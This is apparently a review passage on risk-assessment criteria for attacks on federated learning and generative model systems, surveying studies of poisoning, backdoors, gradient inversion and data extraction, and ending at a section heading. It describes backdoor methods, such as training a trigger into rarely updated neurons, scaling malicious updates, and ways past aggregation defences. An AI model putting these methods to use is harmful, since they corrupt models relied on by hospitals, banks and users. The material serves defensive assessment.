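# Risk-assessment criteria for attacks on federated learning and generative model systems

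## Federated learning, generative models and the five criteria

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate parties. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a coordinating server. The server combines the updates into a shared model without receiving the data. Clients may be phones, sensors, hospitals or banks. In centralized learning, one operator gathers all the data and trains the model in one place. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" for training on mobile phones, whose photos and typed text are useful for training but often too private to collect in a data centre.

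A generative model produces new text, images or records that resemble its training data. Hospitals or companies can train such a model with federated learning, and a data holder can also use one to generate artificial records to give partners in place of the real ones. Both arrangements are meant to get some use out of sensitive data without handing it over, but both leave ways for an attacker to steal the data or corrupt the model.

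In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) review more than 200 papers on attacks and defences and stress that defences involve trade-offs between privacy, security and model performance. An operator therefore cannot simply adopt every defence, and needs risk-assessment criteria to decide which attacks warrant one.

### One round of training

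Federated training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the eligible clients. A phone, for example, may be eligible only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program from the server.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and so computes an update.
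4. The server collects the updates and combines them. It may drop slow clients once enough have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The standard way of combining is federated averaging, from the 2016 paper. If $K$ clients take part, client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over all of them, then the new model is

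$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ has reached after local training. It is an average in which each client counts in proportion to its data.

If three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 patient records, their weights in the average are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If a model parameter starts the round at 2.0, and local training moves it to 1.0 at the smallest hospital, leaves it at 2.0 at the middle one and moves it to 3.0 at the largest, the new shared value is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.5. An unweighted average would be 2.0.

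A dishonest client can use the same arithmetic to manipulate the shared value. Suppose the smallest hospital wants that value to be 5.0. The other two contribute 2.4, so it has to contribute 2.6, and because its weight is 0.1, it must report 26. The server never sees the hospital's records, so it cannot check whether honest training on them would have produced 26, or even whether there are 100 of them. It can notice that 26 is far from the other hospitals' values of 2 and 3. But honest clients' values also differ when their data differ, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit this unevenness. An attacker could also send less conspicuous values over many rounds.

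The amount of training a client does before it reports also affects how directly its update reveals its data. With $E$ passes over its data in batches of $B$ examples, client $k$ takes $E n_k / B$ training steps. Five passes in batches of ten take 300 steps at the largest hospital and 50 at the smallest. If each client instead takes a single step on all its data, its update is the average gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error. McMahan and colleagues favoured more local training because phones have slow connections, and it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. A single gradient gives an attacker more direct evidence of the underlying data than an update built from many steps.

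### Phones and institutions

The two main kinds of federation are cross-device, where the clients are very many phones or sensors, and cross-silo, where they are a few institutions. Avent and colleagues give typical figures for each, and these differ so much that an attack on one kind may be meaningless against the other.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | A million to ten billion devices | 2 to 100 organisations or data centres |
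| Participation | 50 to 5,000 devices in a round; each will probably take part only once in a training task | Each client may take part in every round |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | Each client has a name or identity |
| Availability | Only a fraction of devices at any time; 5% or more of those in a round drop out | Almost always available |

A phone in a round of 1,000 equally weighted devices has a weight of 0.001 and may never take part again. A hospital in a federation of three has a large influence on every round, and the server can link each update to the hospital that sent it.

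Both cross-device and cross-silo federated learning are in use. Google trains models for its Gboard keyboard across phones, and Apple has used the method for its own keyboard and for recognising the phrase "Hey Siri". *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and training across millions of devices. Cross-silo projects have dealt with drug discovery, health records and reinsurance. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes a much more ambitious project, the federated training of a large language model across three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

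In some cross-silo federations, the members hold different facts about the same people. For example, a bank and a shop in the same town may want a model that uses what each knows about their shared customers. They then exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of model parameters, so an assessor has to examine what those results reveal.

### Generative models as system and as substitute

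In *Generative AI Models* (2025), the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describes generative models as models that learn patterns from large datasets and can then produce new content following those patterns. These models have two separate roles in the systems discussed here.

In one case, the parties want the generative model itself. They may train it centrally or in a federation, and the training round is the same as for any other model. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro, 2024) compares nearly 100 papers on the federated case. Much of that work concerns generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples while another learns to distinguish them from real data. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, came later, followed by language models. The review lists training across large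 numbers of devices as an open problem, especially for the newer types, so an assessor is more likely to find a federated generative model among institutions than on phones.

In its other role, the generative model replaces the real data. A hospital might train the model on patient records and share the synthetic records it generates with researchers. This appeals because no real record leaves the hospital. How safe the synthetic records are depends on how much the model has retained about individual patients.

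### The attacks

Names for attacks vary between publications. BSI, for example, uses "data extraction" for two rather different privacy attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, sets out a taxonomy and terminology intended to make the names more consistent. Five classes of attack matter most for federated and generative systems, and they differ in who can carry them out.

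Poisoning corrupts a model through manipulated training data or updates. Any client in a federation can attempt it with only the access it already has as a participant in training, as the hospital that reported 26 showed. To poison a centrally trained model, an attacker has to get records into the operator's dataset, for instance by planting them in a source the operator collects from.

A backdoor is behaviour introduced by poisoning that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs the same access as for poisoning, plus a way to give the finished model the chosen input. In BSI's example from automated driving, the trigger is a yellow sticky note. The attacker adds training images that show the note and carry a wrong label, and the model later misclassifies anything with a note on it. Testing is unlikely to expose the manipulation because the model handles all other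 images normally.

Gradient inversion reconstructs a client's training data from the update it sent. The server is in the best position to do this, even if it is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it receives. Someone who intercepts updates in transit could also try it. The attacker generally needs one client's update, or the combined update of a few clients, and the model from which they started. McMahan and colleagues noted the risk as early as 2016. If a model registers only which words occur in a text, they wrote, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user has typed. They thought the sum of many gradients from a denser model would be harder to attack, but still vulnerable.

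In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker needs a candidate record and some view of how the model responds to it, so anyone who can query the model can try, and so can the clients and the server, which hold the model's parameters. The attack does harm when membership alone reveals something sensitive. For example, if a model was trained only on patients with one disease, membership reveals that a person has that disease.

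In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a trained model to reproduce records it memorized, and access to the model's outputs can be enough. According to NIST, deep neural networks often seem to memorize training data, and researchers are unsure why or whether models need to do so to work well. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Privacy attacks in federated learning* (2024) shows examples that Carlini and colleagues extracted from an image generator and a large language model. It also points out that a trained model remains vulnerable even if the training process was completely protected, which federations can easily overlook. Synthetic data raises the same concern, because the artificial records may include a memorized patient even if the recipient cannot query the model.

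### The BSI studies

BSI has commissioned studies on how to secure AI systems, under the title "Security of AI Systems: Fundamentals". According to BSI's *Project P464*, the office uses them as a basis for its consulting and for developing evaluation criteria. Two of the three bear on federated and generative systems. (The remaining one deals with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and with hybrids of rules and neural networks.)

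BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study of neural networks in general, starts with a threat model that describes what the attacker wants, can change and knows. It recommends testing against at least two attackers, one who knows everything about the system and one who knows nothing. Members of a federation are close to the first, because every selected client downloads the current model.

The study also rates nine features of a system as low, medium or high risk. Established datasets, a single permitted query and a model that advises a human expert rate as low risk. Data of unknown origin, unlimited queries and a model that decides alone rate as high. The explanations mention federated learning twice, both times because its training data have several origins. If an operator cannot trust all of them, BSI sees a possible serious threat to the model's integrity. On that reading, a keyboard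 model trained across millions of strangers' phones would rate high for the origin of its data.

Most of the evidence in the study comes from models that process images, and BSI cautions that methods are hard to transfer to other kinds of data. BSI also restricts its guidelines to existing defences. For future attacks, it advises operators to keep reassessing the system, particularly after each stage of development and each retraining. This advice is sensible for a model, which an operator can retrain or withdraw, but it helps less with data that have already leaked.

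The other relevant study concerns data and models that an organisation provides to outside parties or obtains from them. BSI says it treats this topic separately because security issues arise in particular when several parties share and exchange models or datasets. Members of a federation exchange models continually, and a hospital that gives away synthetic patient records does something close to sharing a dataset. Apheris, a company that sells a federated learning platform, carried out the study for BSI. It examined the reuse of models trained elsewhere, the provision of models to third parties and the sharing of sensitive data with them. It reports that research on defences has produced conflicting findings and that there are no consistent benchmarks. Apheris also concludes that the right processes can reduce the attack surface significantly, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion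 and gives no figure for the reduction in its summary.

### The five criteria

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how, but not which attack the operator should deal with first. Five criteria can help with that choice.

Applicability is whether a given system has the features an attack requires.

Feasibility is whether someone could carry out the attack. Current feasibility depends on the methods and computers available now. Future feasibility is whether the attack may become possible while the target still matters.

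A target's lifetime is how long it matters. For a system, this is the time it stays in use, and for data, the time they stay sensitive. The harm from a poisoned keyboard model largely ends when the operator replaces it with a clean one, but a stolen genome remains informative for as long as its owner lives, and for the owner's relatives after that.

A system's exposure changes as its users and complexity grow after the first assessment, and it is not always obvious whether the exposure rises or falls. More clients mean more potential attackers, but each client also has less weight in the average.

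Attacker value is what a successful attack is worth to the attacker relative to its cost. It is different from the damage to the victim. For example, disclosing a diagnosis can badly hurt a patient even if no criminal would pay for it.

### Applicability as a filter

Applicability comes first because it has a yes-or-no answer and takes little effort to establish. The assessor lists what the attack requires: the attacker's position, what they can see and change, the type of model, and how the data are distributed. If the system lacks one of these features, the attack does not apply, and the assessor need not estimate its feasibility or value. The assessor applies the other criteria, which are matters of degree, only to the remaining attacks.

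Suppose a hospital trains a generative model on its own records and computers, and releases only synthetic data. Gradient inversion does not apply, however well it works in other settings, because it requires a client to send an update to a server. The risk assessment still includes membership inference and training-data extraction.

Some attacks combine one client's updates from many rounds to infer more about its data. Such an attack does not apply to a typical cross-device federation, because a phone will probably take part only once in a training task and the server has no identifier by which to recognise it. In the three-hospital federation, each client reports under its own name in every round, so the attack applies. Applicability therefore depends on both the attack and the system, and a list of "applicable attacks on federated learning" would not be of much use.

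The filter removes individual attacks but rarely whole classes of them. The word-revealing gradient of 2016 needs a model that registers single words, so it does not apply to a photograph classifier, though other forms of gradient inversion may. An assessor should not use the filter to remove attacks that are merely difficult. If an attack takes thousands of queries and a service permits ten a day, the attacker still has query access, so the limit belongs under feasibility. BSI warns that some attacks remain a potential risk even where queries are tightly restricted.

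Whether an attack applies can also depend on how far the attacker is willing to deviate from the protocol. Some published attacks on neural networks work only if the client trains on one example at a time. If a federation uses batches of 64, an honest-but-curious server cannot use these attacks, because it does not interfere with training. But clients download their training program from the server, and a malicious server might send one with a batch size of one. The assessor has to decide which kind of server to expect before applying the filter.

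Operators can also remove a precondition on purpose. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so an attack that needs a single client's update fails the filter, provided that the server follows the protocol. Preconditions can also return when an operator changes the model, admits new clients or opens the finished system to the public. BSI recommends treating any update to a deployed model as the deployment of a new model, which here means applying the filter again from the top of the list.

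### Where the criteria disagree

Attacks that pass the filter can look serious by one criterion and trivial by another. Suppose the three hospitals train a diagnostic model through a server run by an outside contractor, and the threat is that the contractor will carry out gradient inversion. The attack applies because the server receives each hospital's update separately.

The attack's current feasibility may well be low, because the contractor would have to disentangle individual patients from updates, and the largest hospital's update results from 300 training steps on 600 records. The lifetime of the data suggests more caution. The hospitals may replace the model after three years, but the diagnoses will be sensitive for decades, and a contractor who has kept the updates can return to them when better methods exist. McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates can and should be short-lived,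 but federated averaging works the same if the server stores them. Growth has a mixed effect. Two more hospitals would not change the exposure of the first three, since their updates would still arrive separately, but would add more patients to the contractor's collection. Attacker value depends on who the attacker is, since the contractor has a business to lose, while a thief who breaks into its archive does not.

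Assessors who agree on the facts of this attack will still rank it near the bottom of the list if they go by current feasibility and near the top if they go by the lifetime of the data. There are three positions on which criterion should prevail. The first is that operators should rate attacks by what works against deployed systems today, because resources spent on attacks that succeed only in the laboratory are not available for those that succeed in practice. The second is that operators should rate attacks by what may work within the lifetime of the system or its data, because they cannot recall an update or a synthetic record once it is released. The third is that such predictions are too unreliable to build on, and that operators should start with protections that hold against any attack, such as differential privacy, which adds randomness to bound how much any one record can change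 the result.

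## The case for rating attacks by what works in deployed systems today

Defending against an attack takes computing time and staff time and often makes the model less accurate, so according to the first position, an operator should defend only against attacks that work on systems like its own. Its supporters argue that researchers usually test attacks under conditions no real attacker has, such as control of a fifth or more of the clients. Most of their evidence concerns poisoning.

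*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) was the first full statement of this position. Two of its four authors worked at Google, so they knew production systems well, but their employer also had an interest in the finding that such systems are safe. The paper covers untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, but does not cover backdoors.

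### Two realistic attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether they manipulate a client's data or its updates, whether they can see the current shared model, and whether they act once before training or repeatedly during it. They reject six of the eight possible combinations. In two, the attacker can rewrite a client's updates but cannot see the model, although anyone who can rewrite the updates controls the device and can see the model on it. In three more, the attacker can see the model but uses a weak attack, although an attacker with that much access would choose a strong one. The sixth would require the attacker to keep adapting the poisoned data to a model they cannot see.

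Two kinds of attacker remain. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data on some devices before training starts, for instance by giving every example a wrong label, and never sees the model. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into devices, sees the model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and sends back any update they like. The paper estimates that attackers could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, mainly because breaking into many phones is expensive.

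Researchers studying untargeted poisoning had previously assumed that an attacker controls 20 to 50% of clients. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. Even the lower limits of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning correspond to a million and 100,000 phones, respectively. These limits are informed judgements drawn from surveys and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop, rather than counts of compromised devices.

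### What these attackers achieved

The authors simulated three cross-device federations: 34,000 clients with handwritten characters, 1,000 with small photographs and 5,000 with shopping records. The server selected 25 or 50 clients in each round. They used the best published attacks and stronger ones of their own, in which the attacker trains the model to make more errors and then adjusts the size of the update to get past the server's checks. Their introduction gives these accuracies for a server that simply averages the updates:

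| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Their data poisoning results support this, but model poisoning lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. The paper is also inconsistent about the handwriting test, because its results section reports a drop of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning. It also describes a drop from 85% to between 78 and 82% as significant for a production service when explaining why untargeted attacks matter.

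Their scoring also favours plain averaging because it takes the highest accuracy the model reaches under attack. A model poisoner can multiply an update by an enormous number and ruin an unprotected model the first time the server selects the compromised client. In the handwriting test, the server selected 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, making 25,000 selections in total. With 0.01% of clients compromised, it would select an attacker 2.5 times on average, and the chance of never doing so is about $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. In most runs, the server would therefore select an attacker at some point, and the score would reflect the model's condition before that. An operator who tests every version and keeps the last good one could tolerate this, but one who doesn't could end up with a useless model.

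The two simulations were also too small to include one whole attacker at a share of 0.01%, which amounts to half a client out of 5,000 and a tenth of a client out of 1,000.

The case is much better once the server applies a simple check. Norm bounding sets a limit $\tau$ on the length of an update and shrinks any longer update $u$ to that length:

$$u' = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

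In the three-hospital example, the shared value started at 2.0 and the dishonest hospital reported 26, a change of 24. With a limit of 1, the server would reduce that change to 1. The new shared value would be 2.0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.7, compared with 2.5 if the hospital had reported honestly and 5.0 if the server had applied no limit.

With norm bounding or either of two more elaborate rules, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised. In a 5,000-round test of whether slow damage would accumulate, model poisoning with 0.1% of clients compromised reduced accuracy by less than five points under norm bounding and not at all under the two elaborate rules. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was enough to stop data poisoning. An operator who follows this evidence would still defend the federation, but with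 a simple defence rather than a sophisticated one.

### What the stronger defences cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on the photographs, spread unequally over 1,000 clients. Here $n$ is the number of updates in a round.

| Rule | What the server does | Accuracy | Growth of server's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Averages all updates | 86.6% | $n$ |
| Norm bounding | Shortens long updates, then averages | 86.6% | $n$ |
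| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter, then averages | 86.6% | $n \log n$ |
| Multi-Krum | Averages a set of updates that lie close to others | 86.2% | $n^2$ |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 46.9% | $n^2$ |

Krum discards all updates but one, which is a poor choice when clients hold different data. An operator who adopted it for these photographs would lose almost 40 points of accuracy in every training run. Model poisoning against plain averaging lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on the same data. Defences that certify individual predictions as safe also did badly, with accuracies of 64.1% and 74.2%.

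Multi-Krum is accurate but compares every update with every other. In a round of 5,000 clients, that means about 12.5 million comparisons of complete updates, while norm bounding needs only 5,000 length measurements. In his dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, Shejwalkar (2023) goes further and describes many strong attackers, and the defences designed against them, as "of little use in practice".

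The evidence is thinner for federations of institutions. In simulations with 50 institutions, data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging, because the honest members or honest customers far outnumbered the rest. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test model poisoning in this setting, and argue that it is unlikely because banks and hospitals are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally. That may well be true of most members, but it is a judgement about people and companies. Federations in which every member takes part in every round also lack the protection that comes from selecting a few clients out of thousands.

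### Three gaps between research and practice

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) updates the argument and extends it to backdoors. It identifies three gaps between published tests and deployed systems.

Threat models in attack research can be unrealistic. Researchers often let a fixed number of attackers take part in every round, or let attackers choose their rounds, although a real server selects clients at random. Some attacks need the honest clients' updates. An attacker would have to obtain these first, which means waiting for the slowest client and possibly missing the reporting deadline. Many attacks also multiply the malicious update to give it more influence, which tends to reduce the model's ordinary accuracy and so draws attention.

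Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning, that model-poisoning attacks commonly require information from other clients. Of the eight attacks they describe in detail, six use such information, whether from honest clients or accomplices. The other two, sending random noise and reversing the sign of an honest update, require only the attacker's own knowledge.

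The second gap is in how researchers simulate the federation. Many use one kind of data, usually simple images, and one kind of model. They also treat clients as alike, whereas real clients differ in their data and processor speed and have unreliable connections.

The third is in how researchers measure success. For a backdoor, they usually report the share of trigger inputs that the model misclassifies after the last round. But this share can swing widely from round to round, so one good final round may make an attack look more effective than it is. Chen and colleagues average the share over the last tenth of the rounds and report how much it varies. They also report accuracy on ordinary inputs, because an attack that ruins the model is easy to notice.

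### Backdoors under less favourable conditions

To test the effect of these gaps, Chen and colleagues built a simulation framework called TFLlib. It has 100 clients, and the server picks 10 at random each round. Between 1 and 10% of the clients are malicious. They used six datasets: photographs, handwritten characters, news articles, film reviews, shopping records and hospital discharge records from Texas. They trained for 2,000 rounds on images and 500 on text and tables, using plain federated averaging with no defence against poisoning.

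They ran each attack in an "ideal" setting, with similar clients and reliable connections, and in a "practical" one with unequal data, devices and connections. Four attacks ran on all types of data:

- In model replacement, the attacker enlarges a malicious update so that it dominates the average.
- In the distributed backdoor attack, several clients each train on one part of a trigger, and the complete trigger later activates the backdoor.
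- The edge-case attack uses unusual inputs that honest clients rarely have, so their training does little to correct the error.
- Neurotoxin changes parameters that honest clients seldom alter, so later updates are less likely to erase the backdoor.

In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. The practical results, which the authors present as graphs, were much more uneven:

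| Data | Result in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | The edge-case attack remained effective; the other three did much worse at every share of malicious clients |
| Shopping records | The distributed attack did well at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed there; model replacement mostly failed |
| Photographs | Several attacks still succeeded, though success could vary greatly between rounds |
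| Handwritten characters | Even successful attacks could vary greatly between rounds |
| News articles and film reviews | Several attacks succeeded, and the strongest did relatively little harm to ordinary accuracy |

Adding more malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. On this evidence, an operator of a hospital federation could reasonably give model replacement a lower rating, but not the edge-case attack, which worked on hospital records and was hard to notice. The results therefore support one part of the position, that operators should rate each attack separately under their own conditions. They do not support a low rating for backdoors in general, which Chen and colleagues call a real threat.

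The experiment also has weaknesses. The authors attribute the drop in success partly to random selection, but their two settings also differ in how unequal the clients are, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop is due to selection. Their threat model also forbids enlarging updates, the central step of model replacement, so that attack's poor results may simply reflect the rule. They do not publish the scaling values they used.

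TFLlib's simulation of 100 clients also differs from a production system. Each client takes part in about 50 of 500 rounds, far more often than a phone would and far less often than most institutions would. Attackers control a share of clients at least ten times as large as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. An attack that fails under these conditions would probably do even worse across millions of phones, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

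TFLlib also includes untargeted attacks, but Chen and colleagues left out those results because they were incomplete, so the case against untargeted poisoning still rests mainly on the 2022 experiments. Chen and colleagues also postponed privacy attacks, such as gradient inversion by the server, to later work.

### How often an attacker gets a turn

Random client selection is central to the position, and Chen and colleagues illustrate it with two calculations for a federation that draws 10 of its 100 clients each round. Random selection hinders the attacker less than either calculation appears to show.

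In the first case, the attacker wants a 99% chance of having at least four malicious clients in a round. The paper reports that this requires controlling 71 of the 100 clients. The exact number is 69, since the server cannot draw the same client twice in a round, but the difference hardly matters. The requirement of four has a larger effect, because the attacker needs only 36 clients if one per round is enough.

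The second concerns an attack that lasts five rounds. The paper raises the 10% chance of selection to the fifth power and gets 0.001%, which it calls almost impossible. This is the probability that the server selects one particular client in five successive rounds, but an attacker with several clients does not need the same one selected each time.

Suppose the attacker controls 10 of the 100 clients. The server draws no attacker if all 10 of its choices fall among the 90 honest clients. The probability of at least one attacker is therefore

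$$p = 1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} = 1 - \frac{90}{100}\cdot\frac{89}{99}\cdots\frac{81}{91} \approx 0.67$$

The server draws clients independently each round, so the probability of at least one attacker in each of five successive rounds is $p^5 \approx 0.13$, more than 13,000 times the published figure.

Even 13% understates the attacker's opportunities, because it applies to five rounds fixed in advance. An attacker who can start at any time only has to wait for a suitable run of five. The first such run ends after an average of $(p^{-5}-1)/(1-p)$ rounds.

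| Malicious clients out of 100 | At least one in a given round | At least one in each of five given rounds | Average wait for a run of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | About 111,000 rounds |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | About 135 rounds |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | About 19 rounds |

The published figure is correct for the lowest share of attackers in the paper's tests but far too low for the highest. At a 10% share, an attacker could expect many runs of five in the 500 rounds of a text or table experiment.

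The argument holds in a large federation with few attackers, because they are unlikely to be selected in many consecutive rounds. The handwriting test of 2022 had 34,000 clients, so an attacker with 0.1% of them would control 34. If each round draws 50 clients, the chance that a round includes at least one of the attacker's clients is about 5%, and the chance of five such rounds in a row is about 3 in 10 million. An assessor should repeat the calculation with the system's own numbers, including the number of clients per round, since larger rounds are more likely to include an attacker's client.

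### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from companies and other industry bodies and five from universities. All 14 offer federated averaging and at least one technique for protecting privacy, but only three list an aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning. One of the three lists Krum, and the other two list both Krum and Bulyan, a related filter. If poisoning were a pressing problem, one might expect more platform makers to provide defences against it.

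| Stated use | No poisoning-resistant rule listed | Poisoning-resistant rule listed |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployments, in some cases also simulation | FATE, MindSpore Federated, PySyft, FedLearner, PaddleFL, FedML | IBM Federated Learning, FederatedScope |
| Simulation only | TensorFlow Federated, FLUTE, FedScale, FedLab, PFLlib | Flower |

Supporters of the position take this as a sign that practitioners have judged the sophisticated defences not worth their drawbacks. Given the drawbacks described above, that is plausible. But the table shows which defences the software offers, not which ones operators use, and six of the 14 platforms only simulate federations. Operators may add their own checks or never switch on the ones supplied.

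Developers may leave out a defence even when the risk is real, because no customer has asked for one or because it is incompatible with secure aggregation. Rules such as Krum, for example, have to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. A lack of reported incidents would not rule out the risk either, because an operator can be attacked without noticing. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%, and a successful backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

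### A backdoor designed for practical conditions

At least one attack still works without the generous assumptions, which weakens the position. In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the attacker controls exactly one client, does not know how the server combines updates and cannot see other clients' data or training.

The attacker watches the shared model for several rounds to find neurons that training hardly changes. The attacker then picks those that respond strongly to the trigger and trains the backdoor into them alone. Updates from honest participants do little to erase the backdoor, and the rest of the model works much as before.

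The attack was tested on detecting eye disease, recognising faces, predicting loan defaults and filtering malicious comments, in federations of 10 to 100 clients. With a suitable choice of neurons, the backdoor worked on more than 88% of trigger inputs in all four tasks. Accuracy on eye disease fell by only about 2.6 points in the round of the attack, which an operator might mistake for random variation. In face recognition, where each person's pictures were all on one client, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, so the attack would be much harder to hide.

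Shi and colleagues then attacked the loan model on four open-source platforms: TensorFlow Federated, PySyft, FATE and PaddleFL. The 2026 survey lists no poisoning-resistant rule for any of them. The attack's success rate exceeded 93% on each. Chen and colleagues suggest that extra computation can be an obstacle, but it was not one here, because the attack added less than 30 seconds to the client's work and the servers generally wait about two minutes by default. Krum stopped a single large malicious update but not an attack spread over many rounds, after which the model misclassified 94% of the trigger inputs.

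These were the researchers' own installations, not live services. The attack's limits also support rating attacks by what works in deployed systems today. In a separate test on handwritten characters, an attacker needed about 1% of the clients without a defence and 10% when the server limited the size of updates. The researchers concede that their attack may fail with millions of participants, and that they know of no method that truly compromises federations of that size.

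Both sides broadly agree that poisoning is difficult today in federations of phones, but they disagree about federations of institutions. A federation of 10 hospitals is the same size as the one in which a single dishonest member succeeded in the eye-disease test. Its operator relies mainly on the judgement that no member will cheat and no intruder will take over a member's computers. That is reasonable if the members know and audit one another, but the operator should record it as an assumption about the members, not as a finding that the attack does not work.

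### Defences also get easy tests

Researchers who propose defences have their own reasons to choose convenient conditions. Zhang and colleagues find that authors usually evaluate a defence in isolation and against few attacks. *Decoding FL Defenses*, a review of 50 papers on defences, identifies six recurring flaws:

- About 30% of the papers use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits so easy to learn that poisoning has little effect on it anyway.
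- About half spread the data evenly over the clients, so that malicious updates stand out.
- About 40% use a slower training method than federated averaging, which gives an attacker more time and exaggerates the damage.
- Only 24% test a cross-device federation.
- About 40% use simple attacks, such as random noise or wrong labels.
- Only 4% report how the model performs for individual clients.

Changing only the dataset can reverse a conclusion about whether an attack works. When the reviewers tested trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients, the attack reduced accuracy by less than one point on MNIST and by up to 50 points on photographs. In their tests, FLDetector, which tries to identify malicious clients from inconsistencies in their successive updates, found every attacker on MNIST but none on a more varied set of handwritten characters.

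A storage-heavy defence may also offer little advantage over a simple response. FedRecover is meant to repair a poisoned model by estimating what honest clients would have contributed, which requires the server to store past updates. In one MNIST experiment, these took up about 200 gigabytes. On handwritten characters, FedRecover restored the model to about 76% accuracy, while retraining with the honest clients reached about 80% with the same amount of communication.

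The reviewers also provide some of the best evidence for the position. They simulated a language task with about 300,000 clients, using text from the programming site Stack Overflow. A strong attack did serious damage when 20% of clients, or 60,000, were malicious, but it had no measurable effect, even on plain averaging, when fewer than 2% were.

These flaws make elaborate defences harder to justify, since the defences may fail on an operator's own data. They also weaken any low rating that depends on such a defence. If a hospital federation rates poisoning as minor because it uses trimmed mean, and the supporting test used MNIST, the rating has little evidence to support it. The federation would need to repeat the test with medical data, its actual number of members and an attacker who knows which rule the server uses.

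## The case for rating attacks by what may work within the system's lifetime

Attackers can poison a model only while the operator is training it, but if they want the training data, they can copy the updates now and attack them years later with better methods. Under the second position, operators should therefore rate an attack by whether it may succeed while the target still matters, even if it fails today.

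The main argument for rating attacks this way is that underestimating an attack is harder to undo than overestimating it. Defending against an attack that never becomes practical takes computing time and reduces accuracy somewhat, but the federation can switch the defence off next year. If it ignores an attack that later succeeds, it can protect its future updates but cannot recall those already sent.

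Much of the material that a later attack would need is easy to keep. Unless the federation uses secure aggregation, the server can store every client's update. Clients may keep copies of the shared model long after the operator retires it, and organisations that receive synthetic records may keep those indefinitely. Some defences also store such material. FedRecover, for example, repairs poisoned models using an archive of the same past updates that a later privacy attack would need.

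### Two horizons

How far ahead an assessor should look depends on the kind of attack. An attack on confidentiality matters for the lifetime of the data, even after the operator retires the system. Poisoning matters for the lifetime of the model and of any model built from it.

| | Attack on confidentiality | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker has to act | Copies the material now, can attack it at any later time | During training |
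| Methods invented after training | Threaten everything the attacker has kept | Threaten only later training |
| What the operator can do afterwards | Delete its own copies and ask others to do the same | Retrain the model or restore a clean version |
| When the risk ends | When the data are no longer sensitive | When the model and its successors are out of use |

Suppose the three hospitals train their diagnostic model in 2027 and use it until the end of 2029. If the diagnoses stay sensitive for 30 years, the confidentiality horizon is 2057. The poisoning horizon is 2029 only if the hospitals then train a new model from scratch. If they start the new model from the old parameters and use it until 2034, a backdoor may survive into it. A poisoned generative model can spread the damage further, because other organisations may train models on its synthetic records.

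The case for looking ahead is much weaker for poisoning, because new poisoning methods threaten only future training rounds and the operator can reassess before each one. An attacker can plant a backdoor today and use it years later, but only if the planting method already works. The assessor therefore needs the horizon mainly to estimate how long poisoning damage could last, whereas for confidentiality it also determines which future methods to consider.

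### Mosca's rule

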